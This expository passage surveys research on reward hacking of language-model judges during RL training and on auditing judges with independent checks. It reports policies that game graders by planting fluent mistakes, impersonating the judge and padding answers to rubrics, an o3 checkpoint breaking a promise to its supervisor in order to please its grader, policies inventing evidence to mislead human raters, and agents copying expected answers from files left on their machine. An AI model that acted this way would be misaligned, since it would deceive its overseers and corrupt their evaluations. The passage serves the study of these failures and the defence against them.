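An auditor can list near-empty answers and gibberish in advance and search for them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied exploits that look like ordinary work. In one example, the policy got every step of a school mathematics problem right except the final addition, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

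Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on such problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer. Wang tested 12 pairings of the two policies with eight judges, with two to four runs each.

To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang used the fooled fraction:

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

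f is the share of wrong answers that the judge currently accepts, and f₀ is the share at step 0. Wang set each judge's pass mark at step 0 so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. If the fooled fraction, h, is 0, the judge is no easier to fool than at the start, and if it is 1, the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, f rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so h was (0.47 − 0.16) / 0.84, or about 0.37.

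The table shows seven of the 12 pairs. Accuracy and acceptance come from 200 held-out problems at step 0 and step 150. The fooled fraction is the average on training problems over steps 101 to 150.

| Policy | Judge | Correct answers | Answers accepted | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
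| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 0.41 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Held-out accuracy stayed flat or fell, and no pair's average over runs rose by more than 4 points at any check.

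Accuracy might have stayed flat because the training was too short to teach the policy anything, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward explains this policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its flat accuracy with the best judge may have had nothing to do with the judge. Its accuracy collapsed with the weakest judges but was still about 32% at step 150 with the answer key, so the judges do explain the collapse.

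A developer could easily have mistaken these runs for successes, even with the correct answers available. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the accuracy of answers sampled during training rose before it fell. Wang tested the larger policy paired with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge at step 50. Its accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points when it sampled its words at random, as in training, but by only 3.5 points, which could have been chance, when it always chose the most probable next word. Training had mostly made the policy give its most common answer more consistently.

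Zhou proposes a risk score for ordinary wrong answers that, much like exposure, multiplies the share of answers that are wrong by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. For the policy that could not reason step by step, the score before training was 0.79 × 0.65, or about 0.51. The score correctly ranked the settings by how badly they would be affected, but chance also influenced the results. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the policy exploited the judge in three of five runs with identical settings, so one trial run without exploitation doesn't show that a judge is safe.

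### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about what determines how quickly and how badly a policy exploits its judge's errors. Some think the judge's accuracy matters most, while others think it is the gap in capability between judge and policy, so that even a good judge becomes unsafe once the policy is more capable.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, take the second view and argue that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. The Google DeepMind team trained a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell and the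 judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster.

However, weakening a judge makes it less accurate and also puts it further behind the policy. An experiment with only one policy can't tell which change did the harm. Wang combined different policies and judges to find cases where the two views make different predictions. The measure of a judge's accuracy was its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The measure of its lead over the policy was

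lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

With the smaller policy, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.844 and a lead of 2.4. With the larger policy, the 7-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.873 and a lead of about 1.5. The 3-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the other judge, and its final fooled fraction was twice as high. If the lead determined how quickly training fools a judge, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long to reach 0.3. Another comparison of two pairs, also chosen in advance, gave the same result.

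Across all 12 pairs, the final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with its lead (−0.80 to 0.34). This suggests that the judge's accuracy matters more than its lead, but 12 pairs are too few to be sure, since the interval for the difference between the two correlations extends to zero. Neither AUC nor lead was clearly correlated with the speed of hacking.

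Running the same pairs again would not solve this. With only two policies, the lead is always the logit of the judge's AUC minus one of two constants, so the lead and the AUC mostly rise and fall together. The pairs also share judges and policies, so they provide less information than 12 independent experiments would.

The experiment also barely tested the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is more capable than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the policy's 61%. It also came from a different model family. It is still unknown whether a judge fails faster once the policy is clearly more capable.

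Developers can't infer a judge's accuracy from its size. Three judges from different families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had final fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the smaller policy.

Wang's results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, in which the policy exploited the more accurate judge. The type of exploit may explain the difference. An accuracy test uses the kind of answers the policy already writes, so it measures how well a judge detects ordinary mistakes. It contains almost no near-empty answers or gibberish, so a judge can score very well on it while accepting both. Wang also tested only judges that had not been fine-tuned for the task.

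### Policies that follow the grader

In the experiments described so far, policies could find flaws by chance. A model that has learned about grading could also aim for what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models do this.

Ordinary tests can't show whether a model follows its grader or its developers, because it behaves the same either way when the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about their preferences. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one coding style and the company's leadership preferred the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes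 in the style its own grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against the leadership. The balance between users and leadership changed much less. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

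A test of honesty showed a larger change. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after reading documents that said the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest. But the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

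The experiment suggests that an audit of the starting policy could underestimate the risk, although it used invented beliefs and did not show o3 exploiting a real judge's flaws. A policy that learns during training to work out what its grader rewards may start producing exploits that were almost absent at the beginning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for OpenAI's Alignment Blog, recommends auditing checkpoints during training and not only after deployment.

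### What an auditor should sample

To find errors that the distilled model has copied from the judge, an auditor has to read outputs that the judge accepts, rather than those with the largest distillation gaps, and check their quality without relying on the judge.

Before training, the auditor can sample the starting policy on the training prompts, sort the wrongly accepted outputs by type, and estimate each type's exposure. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for each combination of starting policy and problem set, about 5% of the responses in one training run. If a flaw appears in none of the 4,000, its exposure is probably below 0.2, even if the judge always accepts it. Other developers can use exposure to rank flaws, but the level of 1.92 may not be a reliable safety limit for them because it came from one small policy and one set of training settings.

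Much of the sample should come from prompts that the policy rarely answers well. When training uses GRPO, the accepted outputs that influence the policy most are those from groups where the judge rejected almost everything else. These can be found in the training logs without querying the judge again.

The auditor should then repeat the sampling at later checkpoints and look for types of accepted output that are becoming more common. This can reveal a second flaw replacing the first, or an exploit that the starting policy never produced. Some prompts should give no sign that anyone is grading, since a policy that follows its grader may behave differently on them.

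Output length and KL divergence are also worth plotting, because both changed abruptly in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run. But fluent mistakes may not change either one. In the pair where Wang compared lengths, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the other answers averaged 183.

### Why the exploited judge cannot raise the alarm

Training reinforces a flaw only when the judge accepts answers with that flaw more often than the policy's average answer. The judge's acceptance rate therefore rises as flawed answers replace average ones, so sending more outputs back to the same judge will not expose the flaw.

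Suppose the judge accepts 20% of a policy's ordinary answers to hard problems, and 16.6% of those answers are correct. It accepts 75% of answers with a certain flaw, none of which are correct. If the flaw spreads from 1% of answers to 60%, then

accepted: from 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 75% ≈ 21% to 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 75% = 53%

correct: from 0.99 × 16.6% ≈ 16% to 0.40 × 16.6% ≈ 7%

Fresh queries would show the acceptance rate more than doubling while the share of correct answers fell by more than half.

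Exploitation can also make the judge check less carefully. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer could track their length, but it is an ambiguous signal because, with the weakened judge, evaluations also became shorter in runs where a second player criticised each answer and accuracy held up better. The falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth was much clearer evidence, but Kenton and colleagues could calculate it only because they had an answer key.

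## Checks that do not rely on the original judge

A judge that a policy has learned to exploit will keep approving the policy's outputs, so evidence about the judge gap has to come from another source. That source helps only where its errors differ from the judge's, and a judge can go wrong in two ways. It can apply its criteria incorrectly, or the criteria can leave out something the designers want. If R is the score that a perfect application of the criteria would give, then

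J − V = (J − R) + (R − V)

Another model given the same criteria may reveal cases where the original judge misapplied them. It would not reveal that the criteria are incomplete, because it would also give a high score to outputs that satisfy them.

The table ranks five sources of evidence from least to most independent of the judge. The order is approximate, because changing the instructions slightly may add less independence than changing the model.

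| Source of evidence | What it has in common with the original judge |
|---|---|
| The policy's own probabilities | The criteria, and a policy that the judge's scores have shaped |
| Another model family with the same instructions | The criteria, and many errors that leading models share |
| Models with different instructions | Errors that leading models share |
| Human raters | A weakness for persuasive answers |
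| Verified outcomes | Nothing, unless the outcome is also part of the reward |

### A panel from three model families

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of a policy's apparent progress remained when other models graded its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge marked as met. The experiment used no distilled reward model, so it concerns the judge's own errors.

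They repeated the training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as reward. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of criteria in both fields.

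Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts on 300 test prompts in each field. They called a criterion newly credited if the training judge marked it as met at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the whole panel rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one of the criteria with weight 1, the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. A criterion that only two members reject does not count. Because the measure covers only new credit, it leaves out mistakes the judge was already making before training.

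| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit in medicine eventually went to criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. This share rose by about the same amount for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 at step 450.

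The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy is not exploiting the judge more, because random changes in the judge's verdicts may make up a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows. The panel's score helps separate the two explanations. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, so the later credit did not come with better answers by the panel's standard.

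Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections. That is true only if the panel is right when it rejects a criterion. To test this, they compared the models' verdicts with about 3,200 expert labels each in medicine and science, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The panel's unanimous verdict scored between 80 and 81. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These results support the claim that the weak judge was worse, but they don't show that the panel was more accurate than the strong judge, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. The labels also covered answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained to satisfy a judge.

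The two training judges made similar kinds of mistake. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% were multi-part requirements that the answer only partly met, 35% were requirements that the answer implied but never stated, and 29% were requirements that the answer was related to but didn't meet. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but in nearly the same proportions. If the panel shares some of these weaknesses, the exploitation rate leaves out the cases where the panel also gave credit wrongly.

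### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

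Having a judge solve the problem before reading the policy's answer also helps less when the judge and the policy make the same errors. Kim and colleagues simulated grading against a judge's own answers and found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among judges directly. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

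effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and ρ at 0.56, the effective number of judges is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Adding equally correlated judges cannot raise it above 1/ρ, about 1.8.

The correlation also weakens a majority vote. If three judges each made errors on 8% of pairs independently, at least two would be wrong on

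3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 1.8%

of pairs. The actual majority was wrong on 6.7%, only slightly better than a typical single judge. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority was right 68% of the time, less often than the average member (71%).

For a developer checking one judge with another, the second judge's error rate on the pairs the first gets wrong matters more. When one of the three leading judges was wrong about a RewardBench pair, another was also wrong 64% of the time. A second leading model would catch only about a third of the first one's errors.

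A weaker model's errors are more independent of the original judge's, but it gives more false alarms. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading judges and those of small open-weight ones. With average error rates of 11% for leading judges and 34% for small ones, that correlation implies that a small judge would miss about 43% of a leading judge's errors. It would also wrongly disagree with about a third of the leading judge's correct verdicts, leaving many disagreements for someone to sort out. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

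Even unanimous judges can be wrong fairly often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority label from 100 people. The nine judges had an effective number of 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. Some of these items were ambiguous, so the human majority was not always clearly right, but the effective number was also about two on RewardBench pairs.

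The overlap can be even greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

None of these studies tested answers from a policy that had trained against one of the judges. Such training could increase the overlap by favouring answers that exploit weaknesses many judges share. This may have happened with the answers that deceived Liu and colleagues' judge, which also did well with GPT-4.1. A developer should measure the correlation on recent outputs with trusted labels rather than assume it matches a published figure.

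### The policy's own probabilities

Running a panel of leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it would produce if given the rubric.

To calculate it, the developer adds the rubric to the policy's instructions and samples ten answers to each prompt. The developer then computes the policy's average log-probability per token for each answer, once with the rubric present and once without it:

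self-internalization gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

If an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The average gap is normally negative because the rubric makes these answers more likely. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write similar answers without the rubric. With the sign reversed, the average gap estimates the KL divergence per token between answering with and without the rubric.

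In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Some of that correlation is unsurprising, since both rose early in training and then levelled off. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, the reward kept rising until about the end of training, while the gap and the panel's score both peaked earlier. These two peaks were within 100 steps of each other in every run, including medical runs with larger policies. In those medical runs, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the reward's peak.

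The method requires a policy that can already write good answers when given the rubric. The untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the highest score that the weak judge's policy later reached without it. Mahmoud and colleagues also confirmed that the answers written with the rubric stayed good during training. If a policy could not follow its rubric, a shrinking gap might only mean that the policy was moving towards bad answers. If a judge gives one overall score, there is no rubric to add. A developer could put the judge's general instructions in the policy's prompt instead, but the experiment did not test this.

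The larger limitation is that the gap does not reflect anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the final checkpoint, but the panel preferred the untrained policy when it compared the answers without the rubric.

### The same models without the rubric

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the final trained policy with the untrained one on 500 medical prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the judges preferred the trained policy when using the rubric and the untrained policy when judging without it.

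The judges without the rubric also rated five aspects of each answer, and its overall quality, from 1 to 7:

| Aspect | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

An imbalance in the rubrics is a likely explanation for the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria by weight to meeting 42.5%, but met a slightly smaller share of the avoidance criteria. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of false claims increased. Mahmoud and colleagues did not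 train a policy on a more balanced rubric, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

Most of this disagreement comes from R − V, the error in the criteria, since the panel's members agreed that the trained policy satisfied the rubric better. A more accurate judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The overall rating from GPT-5.4 fell by about 1 point with the strong judge and by 2.3 points with the weak one.

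The prompt for the judges without the rubric still told them to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. They also had to rate conciseness, which put long answers at a disadvantage. The reversal therefore shows that the result depends heavily on the criteria, but it does not show which criteria are closer to the intended objective. On HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

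This check used the panel's own members, so a false claim that all three judged to be true would have gone undetected both times. The check was useful because it asked a different question. Smaller changes to a prompt have less predictable effects. When Kohli reworded the instructions for all nine judges, their effective number barely changed, and asking them to reason first lowered it to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues had five small models both choose between answers and rate them separately. The same model's errors in the two formats were less correlated than different models' errors on RewardBench, by 0.08, but more correlated on another dataset, by 0.19.

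### Human raters

People can decide both which criteria matter and whether an answer meets them. Kohli also estimated that ten people provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide. That estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and measures their independence from each other, not from the judge.

A human audit of the judge can be fairly small. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used 150 responses from 11 models, chosen to cover a wide range of judge scores. Three of the researchers rated each response from 1 to 5 without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.786 compared with 0.807). But it tended to rate two kinds of response as less harmful than the people did, so the researchers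 used its scores to track changes during training rather than to measure absolute levels of harm.

If the difference between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, its average over 150 ratings has a standard error of 0.08 points. If the average before training is known precisely, this gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 points. The rated outputs have to come from the current policy, and most should be sampled at random. A developer might add some outputs on which judges with and without a rubric disagree, but sampling only those would miss every error that all the models share.

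Human ratings can confirm an improvement while showing that model judges overestimate it. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the original policy in 13.3%. The human majority preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, with many more ties. The annotators were not experts and the sample was small, but their ratings support the conclusion that the policy improved.

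A judge may agree well with people on one set of examples but not on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on systems that automatically rewrote prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. One judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 code directories, it matched the reference score exactly 80% of the time on those directories. With the same prompt, it matched only 51.9% of the reference scores on the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

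Some of that drop could be chance, since a match rate of 12 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 96%. Also, senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories in the full set, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this treats a language model's labels as ground truth, which the paper argues against. The result still supports keeping the human labels used to tune a judge separate from those used to audit it.

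A trained policy can also mislead human raters. Wen and colleagues found this in both programming and question answering about long passages. In the programming task, the policy was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest official tests. This resembled how the evaluators checked programs, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. After training, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the code had become harder to read. In the question-answering task, policies invented evidence or quoted it selectively.

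That experiment probably overstates how often ordinary training has this effect. In an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded convincing.

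When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, let it reason first and restored the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. With the short passages, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original evaluators had the passages and still accepted more wrong answers after training. The original experiment is therefore still evidence that training can produce answers that mislead people in a hurry, particularly when the policy can't find the right answer.

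### Outcomes that can be checked

For some tasks, software can test the result without relying on a person's or a model's opinion. Wahi describes a case where such a test exposed a false improvement. A judge assessed whether an agent's explanations of contract problems matched those of human reviewers. An automatic optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding the problems.

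A game agent's results, such as whether it completed a task, how far it travelled and how long it survived, are often easy to record. A developer who trains an agent on a distilled reward can leave these results out of the reward and use them only for auditing. If the distilled score and the judge's score both rise while the agent completes fewer tasks, agreement between the two models is no reason to continue training.

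The outcome test can also be flawed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2016 example in which an agent in a boat-racing game earned reward by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. Similarly, Motif's agent, while hallucinating near another monster, made the software register a meeting with the Oracle. A second measurement can expose this kind of error. The Oracle never lives on the first level, so a log of the agent completing the task there would have revealed the exploit. Watching a sample of successful games would probably have revealed it too.

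For programs, the number and variety of tests matter. The full test set in Wen and colleagues' experiment averaged 34 tests per problem and caught errors that the two simplest tests missed. If developers use some tests as the reward, they should keep others for the audit, including tests of unusual inputs.

A policy may also find the answers instead of doing the task. Wahi's agents got a perfect score on all 47 cases of a contract test by copying the expected answers from earlier evaluation results left on the machine. Without file access, the same system scored 68.1%. A faulty case helped to reveal the copying, because the agents passed it even though its reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation, which no honest analysis would do.

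Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them canaries. If an agent passes one, someone investigates before anyone trusts the score. A canary can reveal that an agent has access to the answers, but it would not catch the circling boat, which earned its points within the rules of the game.

Errors in the scoring software can be just as misleading. In another of Wahi's systems, an optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software silently recorded a 3 for each one. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best one. Reporting missing scores as failures would have prevented this.
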